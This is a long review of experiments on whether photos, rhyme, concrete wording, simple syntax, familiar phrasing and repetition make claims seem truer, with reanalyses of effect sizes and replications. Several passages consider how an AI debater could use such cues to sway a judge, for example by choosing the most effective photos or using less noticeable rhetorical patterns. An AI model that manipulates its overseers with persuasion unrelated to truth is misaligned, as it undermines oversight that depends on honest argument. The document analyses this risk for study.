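King-Nyberg (2025) reviews the later tests in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, a master's thesis from the University of Victoria. He estimates that the typical effect is about d = 0.20, but adds that nobody has done a formal meta-analysis and that publication bias may have inflated the figure. In a study he reviews by Fenn and colleagues, people judged the same claims again 48 hours later without the photos, and the effect had hardly faded. In another, by Derksen and colleagues, older and younger people responded about equally.

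A photo's effect depends on which part of the claim it shows. Zhang and colleagues asked people about comparisons such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Rose in three months". A photo of shrimp made people more likely to accept the claim, while a photo of a rose made them less likely to. The rose photo brings to mind the item that is supposed to rise less in price. Prior knowledge also matters. In a study by Abed and colleagues, photos affected judgments of personality descriptions more when participants were less familiar with the person described.

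The effect also seems to depend on contrast between claims. In experiments that Newman and colleagues published in 2015, people who saw a mixture of related photos, unrelated photos and no photos believed claims more when the photo was related, while unrelated photos had no effect. When half of the claims had no photo and the other half had unrelated photos, the photos made claims less believable. When each person saw only one kind of presentation, photos had no detectable effect. King-Nyberg notes that this last experiment may have been too small to detect one. That is plausible, because he reports an effect size of η² = 0.01, meaning that the kind of presentation accounted for 1% of the variation in people's answers. For two groups, that corresponds to a d of about 0.2, which is as large as the usual photo effect.

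King-Nyberg's own data come from six preregistered experiments with 1,752 participants in total (a colleague, Kaitlyn Fallow, ran the first three). In the standard procedure, each participant judged 56 trivia claims as true or false, half with a related photo and half without. King-Nyberg suspected that people partly discount a photo when they can see it as they answer. In a second procedure, participants therefore saw the photos with the claims first, and judged the claims later without them. The exception was Experiment 5, in which they first saw the photos alone. The thesis reports these effect sizes, with 95% confidence intervals:

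| Experiment | Participants | Photo beside the claim during judgment | Photo seen earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3, pooled | 1,000 | 0.20 [0.11, 0.29] | 0.27 [0.18, 0.37] |
| 4 | 202 | 0.24 [0.04, 0.43] | 0.27 [0.10, 0.43] |
| 5 | 275 | 0.11 [−0.04, 0.27] | 0.03 [−0.14, 0.20] |
| 6 | 275 | 0.22 [0.07, 0.37] | 0.36 [0.20, 0.51] |

Photos consistently had a small effect, except in Experiment 5. In Experiment 4, people judged 66% of the claims with photos true and 63% of those without, a difference of slightly less than one extra "true" among the 28 claims that had a photo.

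Separating the photo from the judgment seems to strengthen the effect a little, but no experiment found a significant difference between the two procedures, and the apparent advantage may come from how the effect sizes were calculated. In Experiment 6, both reported effect sizes match dz rather than d. Dividing the t statistic by the square root of the number of participants gives 2.60/√143 = 0.22 for the standard procedure and 4.11/√132 = 0.36 for the delayed one. King-Nyberg estimates that people's averages for claims with and without photos correlated at 0.39 in the standard procedure and 0.75 in the delayed one. Converting dz to d with those correlations gives 0.24 and 0.25, so the effects are almost identical.

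Experiment 5 is harder to explain. Its delayed version probably failed because participants had no claim to connect with the photo, but its standard version repeated that of Experiment 4 and still found no significant effect. King-Nyberg attributes this to chance, since he estimates that a sample of 138 people had a less than 70% chance of detecting an effect of the usual size. That is reasonable, and the interval in the table includes 0.20. But he left the whole experiment out of his final average, which was 0.21 for the standard procedure. Including the standard version, weighted by its precision, lowers the average to about 0.19.

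These experiments also show that photos have a much smaller effect than repetition. In the delayed procedure of Experiment 4, participants who read each claim twice judged 73% of the claims true, compared with 56% among participants who read them once. In Experiment 5, where the earlier phase showed photos but no claims, the difference almost disappeared (56% against 54%).

Photos can also reduce belief. In the standard procedure, 12 of the 56 claims were less believable with a photo than without one. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, but the same claims tended to show the strongest reversals in different experiments. King-Nyberg suggests that when a photo doesn't seem to fit a claim, people look more closely and begin to doubt the claim. When he removed the five claims with the strongest reversals, the effect in the standard procedure rose from 0.21 to 0.28, but dropping the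 least favorable items after seeing the results would raise almost any average.

Because the effect of a photo differs between claims, an AI debater could gain more than the average advantage by trying out many photos and keeping those that made its claims most believable, but King-Nyberg's data suggest that this would be difficult. How often people judged a particular claim true was very consistent across experiments, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82 (1 means perfect agreement). The figure for the photo's effect on a claim was only 0.28, so a photo that worked well on one group of people was often much less effective on the next.

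## Do rhyming statements seem truer?

An experimenter can change the color of a statement or put a photo beside it without changing the words, but removing a rhyme means replacing at least one word. The new word may shift the meaning slightly or make the sentence clumsier, so a rhyming saying can seem truer than its rewritten version for reasons unrelated to sound.

### The original experiment

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, took 50 rhyming sayings about human behavior from two dictionaries of aphorisms and proverbs. They rewrote each one twice, replacing a different rhyming word with a close synonym each time. For example, "Woes unite foes" became "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". Twenty students checked the results, and the researchers kept the 30 sayings that no student remembered seeing before and whose meaning no student thought had changed.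 Familiar sayings would have spoiled the experiment, because repetition alone can make a statement seem truer.

Sixty other students each read all 30 sayings, 10 in their rhyming form and 20 rewritten, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. They rated how easy each saying was to understand and how accurately it described human behavior, on scales from 1 to 9. The averages were:

| Version | Ease of understanding | Accuracy |
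|---|---|---|
| Rhyming original | 7.06 | 6.38 |
| First rhyming word replaced | 6.83 | 5.15 |
| Second rhyming word replaced | 7.11 | 5.33 |

The students rated the rhyming versions over a point more accurate, but no easier to understand. At the end, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh asked them whether rhyming aphorisms describe human behavior more accurately than non-rhyming ones. All 60 said no, and many looked puzzled by the question.

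The size of the effect is uncertain, although a gap of one point on a nine-point scale looks large. *The Keats heuristic* gives no standard deviations, and its test statistics are inconsistent with each other. The overall comparison of the three versions has an F of 9.15 (F measures how far the averages differ relative to random variation). The two rewritten versions have similar averages, so nearly all of the difference is between them and the rhyming version. A test of that one comparison should therefore give an F about twice as large, roughly 18, but McGlone and Tofighbakhsh report 7.54. The dz would be about 0.55 if F were 18 and about 0.35 if it were 7.54.

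They also tested the comparison across sayings instead of people, to see whether the effect would likely hold for other sayings. They report a result significant at the 5% level, but their F of 3.91 corresponds to p = 0.053. Jess Love, in The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, called the effect "about as small as an effect can be and still be reliable", which is fair if the lower figures are correct.

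### A warning about poetic form

In the second experiment of *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) added a set of sayings that had never rhymed. If people simply dislike altered sayings, then changing "Fools live poor to die rich" to "Fools live poor to die wealthy" should also make it seem less accurate. It didn't, whereas "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" did seem more accurate than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks".

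This control accounts for rewording in general, but it can't separate the effect of rhyme from the other effects of a rhyming pair. Unlike "conceals" and "unmasks", "conceals" and "reveals" are a ready-made pair of opposites. Some of the rewritten sayings in the 1999 experiment are also awkward, such as "Great spenders are bad loaners".

The other addition was a warning to some participants to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. According to the abstract of *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, this "attenuated" the advantage of rhyme. Tonković and Marković (2025), in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, describe the effect as absent in the warned group. Both descriptions would be correct if a small difference remained but was no longer statistically significant.

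Tonković and Marković ran their own version of the experiment with Croatian proverbs. They chose 23 that rhymed and 27 that didn't, and 70 students confirmed that both kinds were mostly unfamiliar. In the main study, 153 native speakers aged 18 to 25 rated online how true each proverb was, from 1 to 7. Some of them also saw a sentence in bold asking them to focus only on the meaning and not on poetic or stylistic elements. The average ratings were:

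| Instruction | Rhyming original | Rhyme removed | Never rhymed, original | Never rhymed, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.28 | 5.04 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| With the added sentence | 5.19 | 5.10 | 4.93 | 4.93 |

Rewording again lowered the ratings only when it removed a rhyme. The effect was about a quarter of a point under the standard instruction (d of about 0.30), much smaller than in 1999. In the table, rhyming proverbs were rated 0.32 points higher than proverbs that never rhymed, but 0.08 points of that gap remained after rewording removed the rhyme and may reflect what the proverbs say. Experimenters therefore have to compare two versions of the same proverb.

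Tonković and Marković conclude that the effect persists even when people are told to attend to content, but their data are less clear. The advantage of rhyme fell by more than half when that instruction was added, from 0.24 to 0.09 points, and the study was too small to show whether the drop was real. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, calculated from the reported test, is about −0.13 to 0.43 points, which includes both no reduction and the complete disappearance of the effect.

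If the warning did work less well in Croatia, differences between the studies could explain it. In the original, an experimenter read the instructions aloud to psychology students and explained that a sentence can seem poetic without being accurate, or be accurate without seeming poetic. The Croatian participants read one extra sentence on their own screens and may have skipped it. A debate judge might likewise need an explanation of how form can mislead, not just a line in the instructions. But rhyme is an easy case, because anyone can see which sentences rhyme and so which ones the warning covers.

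### How much weight the rhyme studies can bear

No direct, preregistered replication of the original experiments appears to have been published. The Croatian study comes closest, but it used different sayings in another language, and Tonković and Marković don't mention preregistration. The two original studies are not fully independent, because they come from the same pair of researchers and share some sayings, including the one about sobriety and alcohol. The first had 60 raters, and the second had 100 people, according to Coglode's popular summary, *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are seen as more sincere*.

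In the Croatian study, the difference between rhyming proverbs and their rewritten versions was about dz = 0.25 across both instruction groups. If that is about right, an experiment with 60 people would detect the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance would require about 125 people. When small studies do find a small effect, they tend to overestimate it, because only the overestimates reach significance. The early experiments therefore give good reason to think that rhyme has some effect, but they don't reliably show how large it is. The Croatian figure is a better estimate, though it also comes from a single study.

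### Is it ease?

In their 1999 paper, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh proposed that people use beauty as a rule of thumb for truth. They named this the Keats heuristic, after the poet's line "beauty is truth, truth beauty". In their 2000 paper, they instead proposed that rhyme, like repetition, makes a statement easier to process, and that people mistake this ease for conviction.

The equal ratings for ease of understanding count against the second explanation, but not decisively. Rhyme might make the sound of a sentence easier to take in without making its meaning clearer. People may also fail to notice small differences in ease when every saying is fairly easy to understand, as these were.

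A German study makes the explanation harder to defend. In *Rhetorical features facilitate prosodic processing while handicapping ease of semantic comprehension*, Menninghaus, Bohrn and colleagues (2015) took 30 unfamiliar proverbs and wrote versions with and without rhyme, and with and without the compressed, metrical phrasing that proverbs often have. Their English example is "East or West, home is best", which in its plainest form becomes "Whether it's in the North or South, being at home is best". Twenty people rated the plainest versions easiest to understand. Adding rhyme, compression or both made the proverbs harder to understand by about the same amount. Other participants nevertheless found the rhyming versions more beautiful and more succinct.

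Menninghaus and colleagues argue that rhyme makes a statement's meaning harder to process but its sound easier, and that the gain outweighs the loss. They acknowledge that they had no objective measure of how easily people processed the sound. They infer it mostly from people's judgments that the rhymes were beautiful and succinct, but those are the judgments that ease of processing was supposed to explain.

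Blohm, Dera and Willems (2023), in *Rhyme as reason*, tested the ease explanation more directly by tracking the eyes of 54 people as they read Dutch couplets. Half the time, the researchers had broken the rhyme by replacing its first word with a synonym. Readers found the rhyming couplets more meaningful, but rhyme didn't speed up their reading in general. When it did shorten the time they spent on the rhyming words, it tended to make the couplet seem more meaningful to them. This gives the ease explanation some support, though reading times accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the effect, and judging a line meaningful isn't the same as judging it true.

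Beauty fits the results better, since rhyme consistently makes sayings more attractive, but it may not be a separate explanation from ease of processing. Schwarz treats ease as the source of judgments of both beauty and truth, so on his account people would find a rhyme beautiful and true for the same reason. Separating the two explanations would require sentences that are beautiful but hard to process. The German proverbs come close, but Menninghaus and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether the proverbs were true.

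Memory can't explain these results, because participants rated each saying as soon as they had read it, but it could matter later. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh mention the defense lawyer Johnnie Cochran, who told the jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial that if the gloves didn't fit, they must acquit. Journalists thought the rhyme helped because jurors would remember the line and rehearse it. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh think it also made the line more persuasive as soon as jurors heard it, but nobody can know how the jury would have responded to a version that didn't rhyme.

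The remaining possibility is that rhyme makes a sentence sound like a proverb, and people assume that proverbs have lasted because they are true. The students in 1999 had never seen "Woes unite foes", but the instructions told them that they were reading English aphorisms. They denied that rhyming aphorisms are more accurate, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because someone can reject that general claim and still be more inclined to believe a line that sounds old. An experimenter could test the idea by telling some participants that an advertising agency had written the line last week. If the idea is right, rhyme should lose most of its effect on them.

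### Slogans and reversed phrases

Advertising comes close to that test, because people are unlikely to mistake a new slogan for inherited wisdom. *Rhyme As Reason in Commercial and Social Advertising* (Filkukova and Klempe, 2013) compared rhyming slogans with versions that didn't rhyme. According to Tonković and Marković's summary, people rated the rhyming ones as more original, easier to remember, more persuasive and more credible. But people can find a slogan credible without believing a claim about the product.

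Another way to pattern a sentence is antimetabole, which repeats words in reverse order, as in "all for one, one for all". Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty*, compared such statements with paraphrases in four studies with 797 participants. Tonković and Marković give an example in which a line about looking into the abyss is reworded, so that "the abyss also looks into you" becomes "emptiness also looks into you".

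People rated the reversed phrases as more accurate in all four studies, and the difference was statistically significant in three. But the differences were tiny, at 0.20, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.14 points. Dividing them by the standard deviations gives effect sizes between 0.02 and 0.09. These are probably standard deviations of single ratings, which vary more than people's averages do, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable with the 0.30 for Croatian rhymes. Even so, a difference this small would very rarely change a listener's mind about a statement.

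In the fourth study, Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues also measured how long people took to judge each statement. People were about 11% faster with the reversed phrases, and this difference in speed partly accounted for the difference in accuracy ratings. This fits the ease explanation, but people may also answer faster when they already agree with a statement, so their speed could be a result of belief rather than its cause.

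A pattern like this seems more useful to an AI debater than rhyme, since a judge would probably notice a rhyme in a technical argument and wonder why it was there. Menninghaus and colleagues point out that writers on rhetoric since Aristotle have advised speakers to hide their effort, because listeners who notice it may suspect manipulation. Their German study also asked people to choose the version of a proverb that would persuade best in a suitable context. Rhyme, meter and compression made a version more likely to be chosen only when it had all three, and having just one or two made it less likely.

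### Sayings are not facts

The larger problem is that nobody can check whether "Woes unite foes" is true. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh themselves ask what would count as a woe, whether a truce counts as uniting, and whether foes must be sworn enemies or just annoyed with each other. They suggest that a reader imagines a case that fits, such as two feuding brothers who come together to bury their mother, and finds the saying plausible if nothing in their experience conflicts with it. Almost any saying can pass that test, and people accept even contradictory ones such as "Opposites attract" and "Birds of a feather flock together".

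Unlike a saying, a trivia statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" is either true or false, so someone who judges it true can be wrong. Experimenters can't mix in false sayings as they do false trivia, so the rhyme experiments don't show that rhyme causes anyone to make mistakes.

When people rate a saying's accuracy, they may not be judging its truth. Tracy, Patterson and Halpert (2003), in *A Truth-Based Approach for Identifying the Best and Worst Proverbs*, analyzed ratings of 199 proverbs and concluded that truth ratings appear to reflect how good a proverb is. Several of the sayings in the 1999 experiment are advice, such as "Men should first thrive before they wive", and calling advice accurate is more or less the same as calling it good. Rhyme makes a saying better as a saying, so people could reasonably rate the rhyming version higher without being any more convinced of what it says.

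None of these experiments tested rhyme in factual claims that could be checked. Doing so with trivia would be easy and would show whether rhyme can make people believe something false. Until then, the results apply to loose generalizations about human life, which people have little other basis for judging. Some claims in a debate are of this kind, especially those about people's motives or what usually happens, but claims about dates or steps in a proof are not.

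## Do concrete words and simple sentences make a claim seem truer?

Almost any claim can be written with a more concrete verb or a simpler structure, and few readers would notice the change. If such wording made claims seem truer, it would be more useful than rhyme to someone defending a falsehood. A much-cited 2010 paper reported a sizeable effect of concrete wording, but two later experiments, with about ten times as many participants combined, found an effect close to zero.

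### Two versions of the same fact

In 2010 the psychologists Hansen and Wänke published four experiments on concrete wording. In the first, 46 psychology students in Switzerland rated 52 obscure trivia statements, half of them true, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Each student saw either a concrete or an abstract version of each statement.

Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019) repeated the experiment in English in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*. Their examples include "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" (concrete) and "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens" (abstract), which are both false because Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote the play. Another pair is "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River" (concrete) and "The Roe River is a tributary of the Missouri River" (abstract).

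The distinction comes from the linguistic category model, which Semin and Fiedler developed to analyze how people describe behavior. The most concrete terms in the model are verbs such as "punch", which name an act that anyone present could see. "Hurt" is more abstract, because deciding that one person hurt another takes some interpretation. Verbs for lasting states, such as "hate", and adjectives, such as "aggressive", are more abstract still. Trivia about rivers and plays don't fit this scheme neatly, and some of the abstract statements contained neither state verbs nor adjectives.

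The students rated the concrete versions truer (dz = 0.48). The effect was smaller in the second experiment, which used the same statements (dz = 0.29). These dz values are not directly comparable with the d of 0.49 for repetition.

It is hard to make a sentence more concrete without changing anything else. Dickens comes first in one version of the statement about him and last in the other, and "tributary" is a rarer word than "flows". PsyBlog's *Why Concrete Language Communicates Truth*, a popular account of the 2010 paper, quotes an abstract statement that Hamburg "is the European record holder concerning the number of bridges" and a concrete version that in Hamburg "one can count the largest number of bridges in Europe". The abstract version is also clumsier, and people might believe it less because of that.

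### Vividness and mindset

Hansen and Wänke's second experiment suggested that concrete statements seem truer because they are more vivid. This is plausible because people also judge things more probable when they can easily imagine them, and treat vivid, detailed images as a sign that something is real (Newman, Garry and Unkelbach, 2015). But vividness explains some of the pairs better than others. "Punch" calls up a clearer picture than "hurt", while "wrote" and "is by" probably call up much the same one.

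The other two experiments tested whether wording has to fit the reader's frame of mind to make a claim seem truer. People tend to think about nearby things in concrete detail and about distant things in general terms. Someone moving house tomorrow thinks about boxes, while someone moving next year thinks about a fresh start. On this theory, a concrete sentence should seem truest to a reader who is already thinking concretely.

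In the third experiment, Hansen and Wänke put some participants into a concrete mindset and others into an abstract one before they judged the statements. The advantage of concrete wording appeared mainly among those in the concrete mindset. In the fourth, people saw statements placed on a photograph of a landscape, and judged concrete ones truer in the foreground and abstract ones truer in the background. If this is right, a writer would have to match the wording to how the reader is thinking about the subject, and plain, concrete prose wouldn't always be the most convincing.

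### Two larger replications

Henderson and colleagues wanted a more precise estimate than the original study's 46 people could give. The 95% confidence interval around the original dz of 0.48 runs from 0.19 to 0.78, a range from small to large effects. They wrote a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected data.

The researchers tried hard to give the effect a chance to appear. Hansen advised on the design and checked the translated statements. Four students who didn't know the hypothesis rated how abstract each statement was from 1 to 4, and the concrete versions averaged 1.67 and the abstract ones 3.27. Participants judged truth on a scale with no midpoint, so they had to lean toward true or false, and even a slight nudge could affect their answers. At the end, participants marked any statements they had already known the answer to, and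 the researchers excluded those answers from the analysis.

The first replication used paper questionnaires, like the original, with students at Kingston University in the UK and the University of Illinois in the US. The second was online, with an average age in the mid-thirties. These were the results for the original 52 statements:

| Experiment | People analyzed | Concrete, average rating | Abstract, average rating | dz [reported interval] |
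|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Hansen and Wänke) | 46 | – | – | 0.48 [0.19, 0.78] |
| Replication on paper | 246 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.08 [−0.03, 0.18] |
| Replication online | 220 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 0.11 [−0.01, 0.22] |

The concrete versions scored 0.03 points higher each time, which is equivalent to 3 in every 100 ratings moving up one step on the scale. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the online one came close (p = 0.055).

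Henderson and colleagues also tested the idea of fit. If people think more concretely about nearby places, concrete wording should help statements about those places more. Some of the original statements were about places close to Switzerland but further from British and American readers, so the researchers replaced them with local equivalents. For example, a statement about Hamburg's bridges became one about London's surveillance cameras. In the paper experiment, the advantage of concrete wording was 0.06 points for the local statements and 0.02 for the distant ones they replaced. Online, the advantages were 0.05 and 0.06. These differences are well within chance, and a reanalysis of the data from Hansen and Wänke's first experiment also showed no effect of distance.

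This evidence is weaker than the main result because it rests on only 8 replaced statements for British participants and 18 for Americans, and because distance on a map may work differently from position in a photograph. Henderson and colleagues did not repeat the experiment that put people into a concrete or an abstract mindset.

### What the intervals rule out

Both replications rule out an effect as large as the original 0.48 or the 0.29 from Hansen and Wänke's second experiment. Henderson and colleagues calculated before collecting data that 210 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting a dz of 0.228, and both of their estimates were significantly below that.

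The paper labels these as 95% intervals, but their widths match 90% intervals. Recalculating from the reported t statistics gives 95% intervals of about −0.05 to 0.20 for the paper experiment and −0.02 to 0.24 for the online one. The comparison with 0.228 still holds, because a one-sided test at the 5% level corresponds to a 90% interval. However, the online experiment alone leaves slightly more room for a real effect than the published figures suggest.

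Neither replication rules out a very small effect, and their combined data weakly suggest one. The pooled sample of 466 people gives a dz of about 0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.00 to 0.18. With the local statements substituted, the estimate is 0.08 and the interval just includes zero. If the true effect were 0.09, each replication would have had only about a 40% chance of reaching significance on the one-sided test, so two nonsignificant results would be unsurprising.

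Henderson and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data collected on paper favored no effect over an effect on the scale of the original by 3.45 to 1. The online data favored no effect by only 1.95 to 1, which is close to undecided. They did not include an effect of 0.09 among the hypotheses they compared. FORRT's *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit*, the 2010 paper's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "failed". That label is fair for the original estimate, but it is little evidence about whether the effect is exactly zero.

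The original effect may have been real but specific to Swiss students reading German. Henderson and colleagues reply that neither they nor Hansen had a theoretical reason to expect the translation to matter, and that Semin and Fiedler developed their model in experiments with English speakers. Even if the effect is that specific, advice like PsyBlog's to "speak and write concrete" is unsupported for readers of English.

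### Simpler sentences

Simple sentence structure should be a better test of processing ease than concrete wording, because researchers can check the ease directly by timing readers. For example, "It is into the Missouri River that the Roe River flows" is more complex than "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River". Both sentences make the same claim, but a reader has to hold more of the complex one in mind before it makes sense.

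Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, tested simple and complex versions of trivia statements in three online experiments. In the first two, people judged repeated statements truer, as usual, and took longer over complex statements. But complexity had no effect on whether people judged the statements true. Schmidt and Heck describe this as surprising, since both experiments had enough participants to make a missed effect unlikely.

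The same thing happened when Aktepe and Heck made print clearer, as people read it faster without believing it more. (Heck worked on both papers, so the two sets of results don't come from separate research groups.)

As with pale print, one possible defense of the theory is that people noticed the difficulty and discounted it. Schmidt and Heck tested this in their preregistered third experiment. They rewrote the statements so that the simple and complex versions were equally long, and they randomly varied how noticeable the complexity was. If discounting had hidden the effect before, complexity should have mattered more when it was less noticeable.

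This time people did judge simple statements true more often, but the effect was small and didn't depend on how noticeable the complexity was. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that easier sentences seem truer, but none to the explanation for why the effect had been missing. The result about noticeability is less certain, because showing that a small effect becomes even smaller takes many times more participants than showing that it exists.

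The third experiment may have succeeded because the lengths were equal. Length itself can affect belief, for example if a longer sentence seems to contain more information, and this could have offset the effect of difficulty in the first two experiments. But the difference could also be due to chance, and the three experiments don't clearly distinguish between these explanations.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, Schmidt (2025) argues that the first two experiments show the limits of how far evidence can refute fluency theory. The theory predicted an effect, but the experiments found none, and he could reconcile the two only by adding the assumption that people had discounted the difficulty. The third experiment was a good response because it turned that assumption into a prediction that could fail.

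All these statements were short enough for people to understand either version. In longer texts, plain language may also change how much readers understand, so a difference in belief could come from comprehension instead of a feeling of ease.

### Familiar phrases and comparisons

A sentence can also be easy to process because people have seen its phrases many times. Repeating a whole claim raises belief in it, and Zhang and Schwarz (2020) found that familiar wording also made people more likely to judge a new numerical claim true. This effect is closely related to the repetition truth effect, so familiar wording is a more promising cue than concreteness. Language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in human text, may use familiar phrases by default.

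People tend to agree more with "A is more common than B" than with the logically equivalent "B is less common than A." *More is easier*, which reports a series of studies, found this effect for some sets of statements but not others. Where the effect appeared, people also read the "more" versions faster, and the difference in speed accounted for part of the difference in agreement. Where it didn't, they read both versions at about the same speed.

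Fluency theory predicts that pattern, which is better evidence than a single average would be. But as with the reversed phrases, people may read faster because they agree. *More is easier* also reports that warning people not to rely on how easy a sentence was to read made no meaningful difference, which is less encouraging than the results for rhyme. To notice that "more" had made a sentence easier, readers would have to compare the sentence with its reversed form.

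### Why the first estimates were too large

The table compares three cues that experimenters have tested by rewording single statements. The figures for rhyme come from McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's first experiment and from Tonković and Marković's study of Croatian proverbs.

| Cue | First estimate | Best later estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | dz of about 0.35 to 0.55 | dz of about 0.25 | Probably real for sayings, untested on checkable facts |
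| Concrete wording | dz = 0.48 | dz of about 0.09 | Very small or absent |
| Simple sentence structure | No detectable effect in two experiments | Small effect in a third | Probably small, if it holds up |

The first two effects shrank when researchers tested more people. This is common in psychology, and it can happen without anyone doing anything dishonest.

Suppose the true effect of concrete wording is dz = 0.09, and many researchers each test it on 46 people. About two-thirds of their estimates would fall between −0.06 and 0.24 because of who happened to take part. With 46 people, an estimate has to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant, more than three times the true effect. Only about 8% of the studies would find a significant advantage for concrete wording, and their estimates would average about 0.36.

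If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see just the studies that overestimated the effect. A reader who finds three such papers may think they confirm each other, when all three were selected for significance.

Selection of this kind may not fully explain the 2010 result. Even among the significant studies in this example, only about 1 in 20 would find an effect as large as 0.48. Hansen and Wänke may have found an unusually large effect by chance, or their participants or statements may have had some feature that the replications didn't reproduce.

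An overestimate is also more likely to attract attention than an accurate estimate of a tiny effect, so the best-known findings are often among the most inflated. By August 2018, other researchers had cited the 2010 paper 102 times, which Henderson and colleagues put at about ten times the average for papers from that year. Researchers studying political communication, voting and eyewitness testimony had drawn on it, but nobody had independently repeated the experiment.

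In a registered report, the journal commits to publishing a study before anyone knows the result, so the result doesn't affect whether it is published. This doesn't make small effects easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a dz of 0.09 with an ordinary two-sided test, researchers would need nearly 1,000 people, about twice as many as in Henderson and colleagues' two experiments combined.

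## How long do the effects last, and what weakens them?

Clear print or a rhyme might make a statement seem truer only while someone is reading it, or the belief might last after they have forgotten the wording. Someone who reads "Osorno is in Chile" in dark blue letters could judge it true immediately but have no opinion about Osorno a week later. Advertisers and propagandists need lasting beliefs, but an effect that disappeared overnight could still decide a debate, because the judge only has to stay convinced until the verdict.

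Psychologists disagree about whether even repetition creates beliefs, and *Illusory implications* contrasts two kinds of theory. According to Gilbert, people first believe any idea they consider and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards, so reading a statement once can change what they think. Other psychologists attribute the effect of repetition to the feeling of ease when the statement comes up again, so people needn't have believed it in the meantime.

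Repetition is the best-measured source of processing ease, and experimenters can easily test how long its effect lasts because they choose how long people wait between reading a statement and judging it. Most of what psychologists know about what weakens these effects therefore concerns repetition, and may not apply to rhyme or plain wording.

### How large the effect of repetition is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If half of people judge a new statement true, an effect of this size means about 64% would judge a repeated one true.

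Ye and colleagues corrected that estimate because small studies of repetition report larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if researchers tend not to publish small studies with disappointing results. They modeled how the reported effect grows with a study's sampling error, then calculated the effect expected with no sampling error, which was smaller than the uncorrected average.

The estimate is still rough. The original papers gave no standard deviation for 136 of the effect sizes, and no correlation between ratings of repeated and new statements for 282, so Ye and colleagues filled in plausible values. The estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the values they chose. Their correction also becomes less accurate when studies differ as much as these do. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021, *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*) had planned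 their own meta-analysis but abandoned it because so many papers lacked the necessary numbers.

Raw data avoid that problem. Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, collected individual answers from 59 studies with 12,249 participants. When people had to answer "true" or "false", repetition multiplied the odds of "true" by 1.87, which would raise the share of "true" answers from 50% to 65%. This is very close to the figure implied by Ye and colleagues. However, the database covers only studies whose researchers shared their data, and its analysis doesn't correct for unpublished results.

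In the database, the effect also varies a lot from person to person. On a truth scale from 0 to 1, repetition raised ratings by 0.08 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across people and 0.07 across experiments. If individual effects follow a bell curve, about a fifth of people don't rate repeated statements higher. Researchers have had little success in predicting who these people are. Lesche and Stump describe mixed results for personality traits, and a study by De keersmaecker and colleagues found that neither cognitive ability nor a preference for intuitive thinking made a difference.

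### How quickly it fades

The 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was about as large after weeks as after minutes. But it was mostly comparing different studies, which also differed in their statements and instructions. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested the same people at four delays. (Emma Henderson also led the replications of the concrete-wording experiment.)

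They recruited British adults online and showed them 64 obscure trivia statements, such as "A galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years". To make sure that people read each one without wondering whether it was true, they asked them to sort the statements into topics such as science or sport. Participants then rated 16 of these statements along with 16 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They did the same after a day, a week and a month, with different statements each time. The analysis covered 567 people, of whom 507 completed the final session. These were the average ratings:

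| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference | People who rated repeated statements higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

The effect of repetition shrank by over 40% in a day and about 80% in a month, but it was still statistically significant. The study was a registered report, so selective publication can't explain the result. The effect of concrete wording did not hold up in the same kind of test.

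The effect of repetition was strongest when people had just read the statements, although two explanations predict a weaker effect at first. Some psychologists have suggested that people who remember reading a statement a few minutes ago will discount its familiarity, and others that a statement gains credibility as people forget where they read it.

Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline. They estimated the effect at 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. After they adjusted for other differences between studies, the effect was, if anything, smaller on the same day than within a week. But their analysis, like the 2010 one, mostly compares different studies, and they acknowledge that the effect of delay may depend on what people did when they first read the statements. Henderson, Simons and Barr changed only the delay, so their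 result is better evidence about delay, at least for trivia that people read without judging.

A debate judge reads the whole exchange in one sitting, or nearly so, so the top row of the table applies. The effects would have time to fade only if the judge waited before deciding, and by then the judge would also have forgotten some of the arguments.

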